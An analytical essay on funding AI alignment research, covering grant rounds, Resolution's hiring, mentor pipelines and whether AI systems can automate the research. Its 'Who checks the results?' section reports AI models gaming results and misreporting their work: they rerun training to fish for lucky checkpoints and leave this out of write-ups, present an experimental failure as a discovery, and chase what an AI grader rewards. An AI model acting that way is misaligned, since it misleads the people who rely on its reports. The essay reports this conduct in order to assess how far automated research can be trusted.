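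UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them. It then funded 60 projects. By then, new partners had added £12 million, bringing total funding to £27 million.

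OpenAI supplied £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of that total. The money paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it did not create a new programme or influence the selection. If the whole £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, and OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 projects.

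This round had more proposals that its reviewers considered good enough than it had money to fund. A late donor could fund more research almost at once because the institute had already written an agenda, found reviewers and spent months on the selection. Otherwise, the same $7.5 million would have had to wait until that work was done. Some of the 41 shortlisted proposals that were not funded may also deserve funding, though others presumably failed on merit.

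Many of the grants went to people who already had careers in other fields. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, will use the economics of rules and incentives to study how to control AI systems. Part of their project is about what an AI system should remember, since developers can make it forget in ways that aren't possible with people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict which solution a network will reach.

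Both teams can start with skills they already have. Many good scientists applied, which shows that they are interested but doesn't show that their methods will help with alignment. The grants are less than a year old, and so far the project's clearest results are the applications and the 60 teams. The number of teams still working on alignment when the grants end will be more informative.

### Why Coefficient Giving staged its grant to Resolution

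Resolution began in 2026 under the name Sequent, with founders from Timaeus and from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. The founders include Murfet, Hoogland, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. The Alignment Project's grantees may therefore have lost some of the advisers they were counting on, although AISI can replace those advisers.

Resolution planned to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It wants researchers in several branches of theory to work closely together, because groups that exchange ideas only every six months would have few exchanges before very powerful AI arrives. A few research directors will each choose their own team's staff and direction, which should also ease the management problem because the founders won't have to supervise everybody.

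Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant guarantees Resolution $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The announcement gives no hiring target for that part.

A funder can gain a lot by waiting to see whether an organisation manages to hire. Suppose hiring has a 60 per cent chance of going well. If it does, each million of the last 52 million dollars produces 8 units of useful research, and if it doesn't, each million produces 2. A million dollars would produce 5 units elsewhere, so that is the funding bar.

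If the funder commits the $52 million at the start, each million produces 5.6 units on average. That is above the bar, and the expected gain over the next-best use is about 31 units. If the funder waits and pays only when hiring has gone well, the expected gain rises to about 94 units, solely because the money is spent elsewhere when hiring fails.

Hiring is also a practical condition for funding because its results appear within months. Progress on alignment might take years to judge, and a condition such as "prove three theorems" would encourage researchers to choose easy theorems. An organisation that needs 20 more people to release $52 million may likewise become less choosy, so the funder would have to check who joined as well as how many.

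Conditional money is also less likely to persuade someone to leave a permanent job, which is a reason to make the guaranteed part large. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists Resolution's pay for in-person engineers, from $236,000 for a junior to $930,000 for the most senior grade shown. Employing sixty people at the $451,000 listed for a senior engineer would cost $27 million a year. The guaranteed $108 million would cover those salaries for about four years, with nothing left for computing. Computing will take a share, especially as Resolution plans to automate much of its research.

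Resolution expects to limit how much it spends on any one line of work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving said that spending on computing for a single research area usually has strongly diminishing returns. He gave this as one reason for funding several areas at once, even if one looked best.

### Who has Resolution hired?

The clearest news since August is a new five-person team for agent foundations at Resolution. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists the members as himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They want to continue the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which gave up this work in 2024. The team's projects include the foundations of game theory and how one agent can justifiably trust another.

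Bringing together five experienced people in a few months is a fast start in a branch of research that may have had only 18 staff across its main organisations. But the new money went to existing researchers, who needed colleagues, computing and a shared place to work rather than training. Garrabrant and Demski, for example, had won a prize for agent foundations in 2018. If some of the researchers would otherwise have left the subject, the grant may work rather like the one that kept Soviet scientists in research, but it adds less if they would have done similar work anyway.

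Other signs are harder to interpret. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff*, an AI-written summary of a July job advert, said Resolution was growing to more than 60 staff in six months. That would be much faster than the founders planned, and the summary could be wrong. Resolution's job advert *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* says the programme's research agenda is still being developed and early recruits will help shape it. Experienced philosophers might welcome that freedom, but it would leave beginners with little to start from.

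Gillen thinks the team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he considers efforts to delay it generally more important. A funder who expects superintelligence within two or three years should weigh his opinion heavily, since the grant pays him.

### Taking founders and leaving out beginners

Resolution warned that it may compete for experienced researchers who could help found new organisations. This could matter more than the usual competition for staff, because if an organisation hires a senior researcher who was about to start a group of ten, that group may never form.

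Resolution also said it didn't plan to recruit or develop people who still needed substantial mentoring. That is sensible for an organisation in a hurry, because its senior staff can spend their time on research and it can grow from a handful to 60 people faster than if it had to train them. But the mentor model shows that a research direction suffers if its best teachers stop teaching. Resolution acknowledged that it might reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and asked how the field could create jobs similar to postdoctoral posts for those with their own ideas.

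The policy has softened somewhat. Gillen's team plans to hire interns and junior researchers after recruiting more experienced people. Resolution's co-founder Alex Holness-Tofts mentors MATS fellows in a stream for people who want to start organisations, recruit staff or run research operations. The projects suggested in MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* include improving Resolution's fellowship and writing a guide for researchers new to managing a team. Such projects would build management capacity, but they wouldn't replace two years with a research mentor.

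The grant also gives Resolution a small budget to fund researchers elsewhere, as well as tools and services that the whole field shares. In principle this could repair some of the harm. Resolution's staff probably know better than most grantmakers which young theorists deserve support, but choosing them takes time away from research.

### Thirty mathematicians for a semester

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute tries to bring in people who haven't worked on AI safety before. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that up to 30 mathematics professors will spend a semester in the San Francisco Bay Area, learning from and working with people who build the most advanced models. The institute's scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026. He then took leave from the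 University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

Spending all of the $10 million that Coefficient Giving approved in 12 days on one semester with 30 visitors would come to about $333,000 per visitor. The institute could probably spread the money over several groups.

Visiting for a semester is a much smaller commitment for a professor than leaving a tenured job, so more professors may come, but they can also easily go home and resume their old work. The largest benefit might come from the few who instead give alignment problems to their own doctoral students. A professor with five students could add more people to alignment theory than many fellowships do, and would know how to supervise them. However, the engineers who are supposed to teach the visitors have demanding jobs.

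The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit, is a more permanent effort led by cryptographers known for turning vague ideas into precise definitions. Cryptographers had to define what it means for a message to be secure before they could prove that any method kept it secure. RESI hopes to do the same for the safety of AI systems. If it succeeds, it could give many other groups well-defined problems to work on.

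### Can a funder order new organisations?

Through Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving is looking for founders as well as researchers. It argues that AI has serious problems that nobody is responsible for, and that someone needs to build organisations to handle them. It contrasts AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors. Coefficient Giving thinks staff at the leading AI companies are especially promising candidates.

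These people know the technology, and some could manage a team. But those who leave a company to found an organisation give up high pay and stop any safety work they were doing there. Project Tailwind began in September 2026, so it's too early to know how many founders it has found or how well they do. The project also covers much more than alignment research, and a successful auditing firm wouldn't do much for alignment theory.

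GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, pays people while they work out what to found. Its *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) offers a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. A founder can use the year to find out that an idea is bad before hiring anybody, which is much cheaper than closing an organisation with 15 staff. Coefficient Giving could do the same for neglected research directions by paying a mathematician for a year to visit existing groups, write problem statements and find two colleagues before deciding whether to start a new group.

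### Established scientists or beginners?

Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI found it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior researchers. He now hopes to attract leading mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who are new to alignment. He argued that the world has barely tried putting its best researchers on alignment, so some important definitions may still be easy to find. Someone might make progress in six months or a year if these definitions need only simple mathematics, but it could take decades if they need a deep new theory.

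Anthropic has opened a residency for the same kind of person. It lasts six weeks to six months, gives each resident a mentor, and pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning. Anthropic argues that as AI models improve, research depends more on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, which experienced scientists already do well.

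That may be too optimistic. A mathematician's sense of which conjecture is promising comes from years of working on similar ones, and it may be a poor guide to neural networks. The studies of scientists who change topic suggest that the distance between the old topic and the new one matters. Still, someone who has supervised ten doctorates in physics won't need to learn how to run a project or help a student who is stuck.

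The cost per new mentor differs less between established scientists and beginners than their salaries suggest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a funder pays established scientists $400,000 each for a year of retraining, and one in three stays in the research direction and starts to mentor. Beginners cost $100,000 each per year for three years, and one in four becomes a mentor. Each trainee takes up 15 per cent of an existing mentor's time during training.

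| For each new mentor | Established scientists | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| People trained | 3 | 4 |
| Time | 1 year | 3 years |
| Pay | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Existing mentors' time | 0.45 years | 1.8 years |

The pay comes out the same, but the established scientists are ready two years sooner and use a quarter as much of the mentors' time. For a direction with four mentors, the reduced demand on their time could be the most important difference. But the result depends heavily on how many scientists stay. If only one in 12 does, each new mentor costs $4.8 million and takes as much of the existing mentors' time as training beginners does.

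An established scientist who doesn't stay in the field usually returns to their old job and may leave little behind, while a beginner who never becomes a mentor may still be a useful member of someone's team. Beginners also have fewer fixed ideas, which could help where experienced people disagree about the research questions. A research direction that recruits only established scientists will eventually need successors.

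PIBBSS, a research organisation, and its partner Iliad announced a six-week residency in 2025 for people who could apply mathematics to alignment. They wanted participants to go on to raise money, start new research groups or support existing projects. Six weeks is probably too short to teach a good mathematician to judge work in the field, but it is long enough to find out whether they like the subject. A funder might use a programme that short to choose people, then support the best of them for two or three years.

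### How soon to expect results

Philanthropists can now fund AI safety very quickly. Resolution got its $160 million six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. Recruiting and training people takes longer. Resolution gave itself two years to recruit 40 to 80 staff, nearly all of them already trained, and a beginner who starts today may not be able to train others until about 2029.

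Research takes longer still, and the first papers will be weak evidence of what the money achieved. Work that Resolution publishes in its first year will draw mostly on ideas its staff had before they joined. An economist who uses an Alignment Project grant to adapt an existing theory will also rely mostly on earlier ideas. After two or three years, a funder could learn more by checking whether researchers outside these groups use the groups' definitions and tools, and whether the professors who came for a semester have students working on alignment.

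Irving's hope offers an earlier test. If newcomers from mathematics or physics produce a definition by the end of 2027 that other alignment researchers build on, the shortage of trained people was less serious than it looked, at least in theory. If they fail, the result will be harder to interpret, because the problem might need deeper mathematics or the newcomers might need more time.

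## Can AI systems replace the missing people?

AI systems could take over much of alignment research before today's beginners are ready to train anyone. If researchers can buy computing to run AI systems that do research, they can use more money without finding more people. Four theorists could start a thousand copies of an AI model in an afternoon, whereas training a fifth theorist would take them more than a month.

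Money spent on computing also doesn't go to raises for existing staff. Doubling a small research direction's computing budget buys about twice as much computing, because its purchases are too small to affect the price.

Resolution said it would prepare to raise at least ten times its initial target if it could show that many automated investigations work in parallel. With $1 billion and 80 staff, it would have more than $12 million per person, most of it presumably for computing.

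Money doesn't always buy access to the best models. Resolution expects AI companies to hold back some of their strongest models from wide release for long periods. A company may refuse to share them with an outside organisation that lacks good security, or may not be free to decide alone who gets access.

### What AI systems can do already

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). *OpenAI withdraws three preprints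 a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the three had a sign error.

The model needed no mentor or visa, and it didn't lose a year when it moved from one branch of mathematics to another. But it needed the 4,000 problems, and a neglected research direction has far fewer. If alignment theorists gave a similar model 20 precise problems and it made progress on the same share, they would have about two results and would have to write more problems. The share could be much higher or lower in alignment, but either way the model would use up good problems far faster than people do.

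METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

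The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

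METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at Anthropic's own research instead of test tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI systems doing AI research probably explained most of the speed-up.

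METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. That analysis would have been more useful to an alignment funder than the headline figure, because Anthropic has many experienced researchers to direct its AI systems, and a research direction with four such researchers may not benefit as much from AI.

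### Why checkable answers matter so much

Most of this evidence comes from work whose results a computer can check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In mathematics and programming, software can check each attempt, so a model can practise millions of times without a person watching. Such training is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear, such as when choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

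Checking is just as useful after training. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each $10 attempt. Making 500 independent attempts would cost $5,000 and give an over 99 per cent chance of at least one correct proof, which a proof checker would find. If no computer could check the attempts, somebody would have to read all 500 to find about five correct ones.

Alignment theory could gain more from AI systems than less formal research directions do. Theorists are hard to recruit and slow to train, but much of their work is proving things. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task "crisp" if someone can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, and "fuzzy" if reasonable experts may disagree about whether the answer is good. Proving a stated theorem is crisp, but deciding whether the theorem is relevant to a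 real AI system is fuzzy, as is most research on questions such as whether it makes sense to say that a language model has goals.

Experimental directions fall somewhere in between. AI agents can write the code and run the experiment, but someone has to decide what the result means. So a theory group that could barely use an extra $1 million for salaries might use $1 million of computing well, provided it can state its problems precisely. The four theorists who can't yet divide up their question would benefit much less.

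### Proofs as a filter

Resolution bases its plans partly on this difference. AI agents can propose far more ideas than people can investigate, so the hard part is telling real progress from apparent progress. Resolution thinks theory helps because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and even a rough, incomplete proof is worth hundreds of them.

Suppose AI agents suggest 100 variants of a training method meant to make models answer honestly. Testing each variant on a few networks would show only how those networks behaved. A proof might show that, under stated assumptions, the chance of a dishonest answer falls to a tolerable level as training continues. For many variants, an attempted proof would fail by revealing a case where a model earns full reward for a false answer. Researchers could drop those variants without running any experiments.

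Ideas that get past the theory would then be tested in experiments. If a bad idea has a one-in-five chance of getting past the theory and an independent one-in-five chance of getting past the experiments, only one bad idea in 25 gets past both. A proof and an experiment are less likely than two human reviewers to go wrong in the same way.

Resolution acknowledges that its theories will describe simplified systems, so even a formal proof will leave doubts that an experiment could reduce. It also says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and a proof checker will accept a theorem about the wrong definition. It expects its early automation to resemble ordinary programming with AI agents, where people and models take turns, and it isn't confident that automated research will work in time. Two of its founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, also co-wrote Bowkis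 and colleagues' warning about automated alignment.

### Tools get cheaper first

AI systems help more with the shortage of tools than with any other shortage. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years. Teams increasingly let agents build whole features alone.

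In the earlier example, a tool took six months to build and saved each group one month, so it wasn't worth building for a research direction with only four groups. If AI agents cut the work to three weeks, even a single group would save time by building it. A university lab whose projects are waiting for a research engineer could also start them, though it would still need enough computing power.

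### Can a model write a good problem?

Models are much worse at choosing questions than at answering them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI systems with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scientist's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention a broader analysis in which AI's taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Both findings could be right, since choosing the next experiment within a project is easier than deciding which project to start.

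METR tested AI models on a task close to writing a problem statement. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, which need a precise task and a way to tell whether a system has succeeded. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch applies to employees. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Much the same difficulty keeps newcomers out of a vague field. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research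 tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

These results may soon be out of date. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent in the November tests, compared with 65 per cent for the leading models in October. Epoch has also removed one task, making a basic chart, because a model can now usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work.

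Meanwhile, a theorist can use a model that is good at solving problems to improve the problems people write. Before the invented problem about networks that gather wood goes online, an AI agent could spend a weekend looking for tricks that would solve it without teaching anyone anything. It could also train the 200 networks. The theorist would still have to decide that predicting behaviour in a new setting is the right thing to study, but writing a problem might take a week instead of a month.

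### Mentors and the work that beginners used to do

A trainee with a good AI model needs less help with code and background reading, so a mentor may have time for a fourth trainee. The model helps less with research taste. Resolution says current models have less of it than the best human researchers.

AI systems may also make experienced people more valuable compared with beginners. The employers MATS interviewed said that senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than junior ones. An experienced engineer notices when a model has designed a program badly and tells it what to change, while juniors often accept the code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite everything. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people with research taste to direct AI systems.

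Models have improved a great deal since those interviews. Better models make fewer design mistakes, which could help beginners most, but they also take on more of the tasks that employers used to give beginners. MATS's evidence isn't enough to show which effect is larger, but it suggests that an organisation choosing between paying for a junior researcher and paying for more computing has less and less reason to choose the researcher.

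That choice would harm the research direction, because beginners learn to judge research partly by doing its simpler parts. In the earlier mentor model, four mentors grow to about 21 after nine years if each mentor trains three people every three years. If each trains only two, because AI agents do the third trainee's work, there are 13 or 14. Research output might rise throughout those nine years while the number of people able to judge it fell further behind.

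A funder might reply that nine years is far too long to plan for. If METR's trend continued for the three years it takes to train a beginner, the time horizon would double ten times, from 27 hours to almost 14 years of full-time work. An extrapolation that long is not very reliable, and it covers only tasks with checkable answers. Still, it is a good reason not to spend a trainee's three years mainly on programming.

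Existing mentors could have a larger effect even without trainees. Resolution compares them to successful professors, whom universities give bigger laboratories so that their taste guides more work. AI agents could act as such a laboratory for a single theorist. Resolution also hopes to collect data on how experts make research choices, which models could use to learn better taste and possibly replace the mentors.

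### Who checks the results?

Epoch's InnovationEval tests models on research in which they have to judge their own success. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper, which neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the paper's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

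Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. Newer models scored higher, but they had probably seen the original paper in training, and they still didn't fully match it.

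An AI system can also present its own mistake as a discovery. In one of Epoch's work tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the tested models too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who runs such experiments would probably spot the error quickly, but a funder outside the field might be impressed by the result.

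Using another AI system as the judge doesn't yet solve the problem. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested an automated reviewer of research papers and concluded that nobody should rely on it alone, and that a lack of computing power was not what held automated research back. The models METR tested did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is worrying for alignment theory, where reviewers must often assess arguments that no experiment can settle.

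Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated alignment research to become harder to catch than human errors, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards models for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones those judges miss. Models also make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent writing a test for secret scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

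Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion if they are combined as though their errors were independent. Suppose ten studies each support the claim that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on the same measure of honesty, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the measure doesn't work, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 per cent. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share such assumptions, and may share too many for anyone to trace.

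In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because nobody can safely test a very powerful AI system by releasing it to see whether it does harm. The argument is stronger for the final decision that a powerful system is safe than for everyday research on small networks, where a wrong paper wastes some time and another group can repeat the experiment. Their paper doesn't measure how often expert reviewers miss AI-written errors compared with human ones, which a funder would need to know to decide how much computing to buy.

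### What cheap papers did to arXiv

Papers that are easy to produce can quickly strain even light checking, as the preprint server arXiv shows. Its volunteer moderators decide whether a paper is suitable for the site, not whether it is correct. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

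On 1 October, arXiv temporarily limited every author to two submissions a month while it improves its procedures. Avasthi (2026) objected that the time arXiv's volunteers have now determines how much science enters the record each month, regardless of how much is being done. Someone who works with AI agents can go from one result to the next question in days, and the limit treats careful and careless authors alike.

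The limit hasn't reduced total submissions so far. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. Some of the growth must be good research that people can now finish faster. But moderators have to look at every submission to find the good ones, and a small research direction has far fewer people who can do this.

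### If judging were the only scarce input

Suppose AI systems could do everything in a research direction except decide which papers are good. In this example, which uses invented numbers, four experts each spend 500 hours a year reading AI-written papers. Each paper takes ten hours to read, so together they can read 200 a year. Each paper costs $1,000 in computing, 5 per cent are good, and the experts recognise every good one they read. An automated filter can discard some papers before the experts see them. The experts read about 200 papers in every row.

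| Automated filter | Papers produced | Computing | Good papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $200,000 | 10 |
| Weak: passes 80% of good papers and 50% of bad | 388 | $388,000 | 16 |
| Strong: passes 80% of good papers and 6% of bad | 2,060 | $2.06 million | 82 |

Without a filter, this direction can use only $200,000 of computing a year, however cheap and capable the models are. The next $1 million would pay for papers that nobody reads. The weak filter adds only six good papers, but a strong filter raises the limit tenfold, so Resolution's argument about proofs matters to funders as well as theorists.

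A strong filter also makes experts more valuable. A fifth expert would find two or three more good papers a year without a filter, and about 20 more with the strong one. AI companies would want the same people to judge their own automated research, so salaries for good judges could rise steeply. Most of a funder's larger budget might then again go to people already in the field.

If AI systems could judge papers as well as the experts, the limit of 2,000 reading hours would disappear. At the same prices, $20 million would buy 20,000 papers, about 1,000 of them good, and a research direction with four people could use that money in weeks. Other limits would eventually appear, because somebody has to supply questions worth 1,000 good papers, and AI companies have to test the best methods on their own models and adopt them.

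Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get such a judge. Developers could train models on judgements that people can check and hope the skill carries over to judgements that people can't check, or they could break a hard judgement into parts that are easier to check. They think both approaches have unsolved problems. With the second, for instance, it's still unclear how to combine ten pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumption.

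A model could also learn to tailor its work to the automated judge, as applicants do to a grantmaker. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted, though this is one commentator's impression of one model. Resolution plans to have models from different families check each other's work, which should help if the families make different mistakes.

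A funder could test an AI judge before relying on it, by checking whether it finds the same flaws in proposals as experts do. The test would need new proposals with flaws that only a few people know about. Current models have probably been trained on the counterexamples that experts in the contest on eliciting latent knowledge published in 2022, and could simply repeat them. Four experts might need several weeks to write 50 new proposals, and would have to keep them off the internet.

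## How can a capacity limit be told apart from misallocation?

Until AI systems can judge research as well as experts do, a funder has to work out why a research direction is small. A capacity limit, misallocation or low value could each explain a small budget, so the funder needs evidence that distinguishes between them.

### What each explanation predicts

| What the funder looks at | If the direction is at capacity | If funders have wrongly passed it over | If the research has low value |
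|---|---|---|---|
| Strong proposals rejected for lack of money | Few | Many, if people still bother to apply | Few, since funders reject proposals because the results wouldn't matter |
| Jobs advertised at higher pay | Stay empty | Fill | Fill |
| Money already granted | Some stays unspent | Gets spent | Gets spent, on competent work few people need |
| Staff hired with a new grant | Come mostly from other groups in the direction | Come mostly from outside it | Come mostly from outside it |
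| A well-publicised funding call | Brings few good applicants | Brings many | Brings many |

The last two columns are nearly the same. If jobs fill and a call brings good applicants, the direction can absorb money, but that doesn't show that anyone needs the research. Funders' reasons for rejecting proposals don't help much either, because a funder will say that the results wouldn't matter whether they are underrating the direction or judging it correctly. Somebody who understands the work has to judge its value, or funders have to wait to see whether other researchers use it.

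Each observation can also mislead. A job may stay empty because the contract lasts only a year. An organisation may leave money unspent so that it can promise salaries. The first people hired with a new grant will often already be working in the research direction, since they can start at once, so it is worth checking again after three years.

Rejected proposals are useful evidence only if the funder would have funded them with a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes close to publishing which ones it would have funded. It bases its recommendations on numerical estimates of the marginal utility of a grant to each organisation, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). It also published a list, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which includes Timaeus.

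A low number of applications is weak evidence for any of the three explanations, because a mathematician who has never seen a funder support a subject has little reason to spend a month on a proposal about it. Suppose a funder starts out thinking the explanations are equally likely, then receives very few applications. If the chance of so few applications is 90 per cent when a direction is at capacity and 80 per cent under each of the other two explanations, the probability of a capacity limit rises only from 33 to 36 per cent.

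The funder then advertises well-paid five-year positions, and 20 good applicants appear. If the chance of that is 10 per cent when the field is at capacity and 60 per cent otherwise, the probability of a capacity limit falls to about 9 per cent. Misallocation and low value are then at about 46 per cent each. The response is evidence against a capacity limit, but it doesn't help settle whether the research is worth doing.

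### When past neglect causes today's limit

Suppose a research direction had four mentors six years ago, and funders have ignored it since. Its trainees took jobs elsewhere, and it still has four mentors. Under the earlier mentor model, steady support would have given it about 12 by now. A funder today will correctly find that it can use very little money, but its researchers may also be right that funders made a mistake six years ago.

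Misallocation can create a capacity limit that then sustains itself. Students see no jobs in the direction and choose another, so the funder sees no applicants and creates no jobs. Every observation in the table would then point to a capacity limit, because the table describes the direction's present state and not how it got there. Recognising the earlier misallocation doesn't produce eight more mentors, but it suggests paying for training before many more research projects.

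However, researchers in almost any small field, even a worthless one, could make the same complaint, because the field would have more experts today if somebody had paid for them. To show that the neglect was a mistake, they need evidence about the value of the work and about what happened at the time, such as whether good people were refused grants or left for jobs they liked less.

### Counting what a grant builds

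People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about the diagnosis, because a grant can pay for research now and train people who do research later. Suppose the funding bar is 1. A grant to a small theory group would produce research worth 0.4 over the next two years, and the people it trains would later produce research worth 0.9. The total is 1.3, so the grant passes.

If little time remains before advanced AI, half of that later research may come too late. The later part would then be worth 0.45 and the total 0.85, so the grant would fail. It passes only if the funder expects at least two-thirds of the later return.

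Someone who counts only the 0.4 will say the group can't use the money, while someone who counts the full 1.3 will say funders are wrong to pass the group over. If funders become so rich that their bar drops to 0.8, the grant passes even when time is short.

The later return also depends on other people's budgets, because newly trained researchers need employers. Money has already attracted people to alignment once and then disappeared.

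### Three diagnoses in five years

In a 2021 online discussion, one participant was "really quite confident" that a lack of money was not holding alignment research back. The participant said that about $5 billion to $10 billion was ready for promising work, and that everything that looked very promising already had funding.

Another participant wondered whether this just meant that the problem was hard, in which case funders should pay for unpromising projects too. The reply was that there are so many possible approaches that funding them at random has almost no chance of bringing a solution closer. Bad work can also drive good researchers away.

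In *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (July 2023), John Wentworth wrote that he was hearing the opposite. One commenter blamed FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX had given away a lot of money with a low bar, so new projects started and more people entered the field. The exchange then collapsed, which left more people applying for less money. It never paid some of the grants it had promised, and some organisations were afraid to spend what they had received in case they had to return it.

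Even then, funders had different problems. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants, confirmed that it needed money. But staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had told another commenter that they lacked qualified grantmakers. Someone objected that Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar for grants because there was less money overall.

The commenters' figures for 2022 suggest how both could be true. Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants worth more than $70 million, or about $1.3 million each, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 grants averaging $38,000. A small fund can run out of money while a large one runs out of staff time, so an individual who needs $20,000 will notice the lack of money, and a new organisation that needs $2 million will notice the lack of staff time.

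The field was short of money, but it couldn't necessarily have used any amount. In the same discussion, someone asked how $100 billion a year could slow progress. Someone replied that alignment has nothing like the clinical trials that eventually show which cancer treatments work, so useless projects could take over the field. Another commenter agreed that funding stops helping at some point, but thought alignment was nowhere near that point because it had fewer researchers than linguistics.

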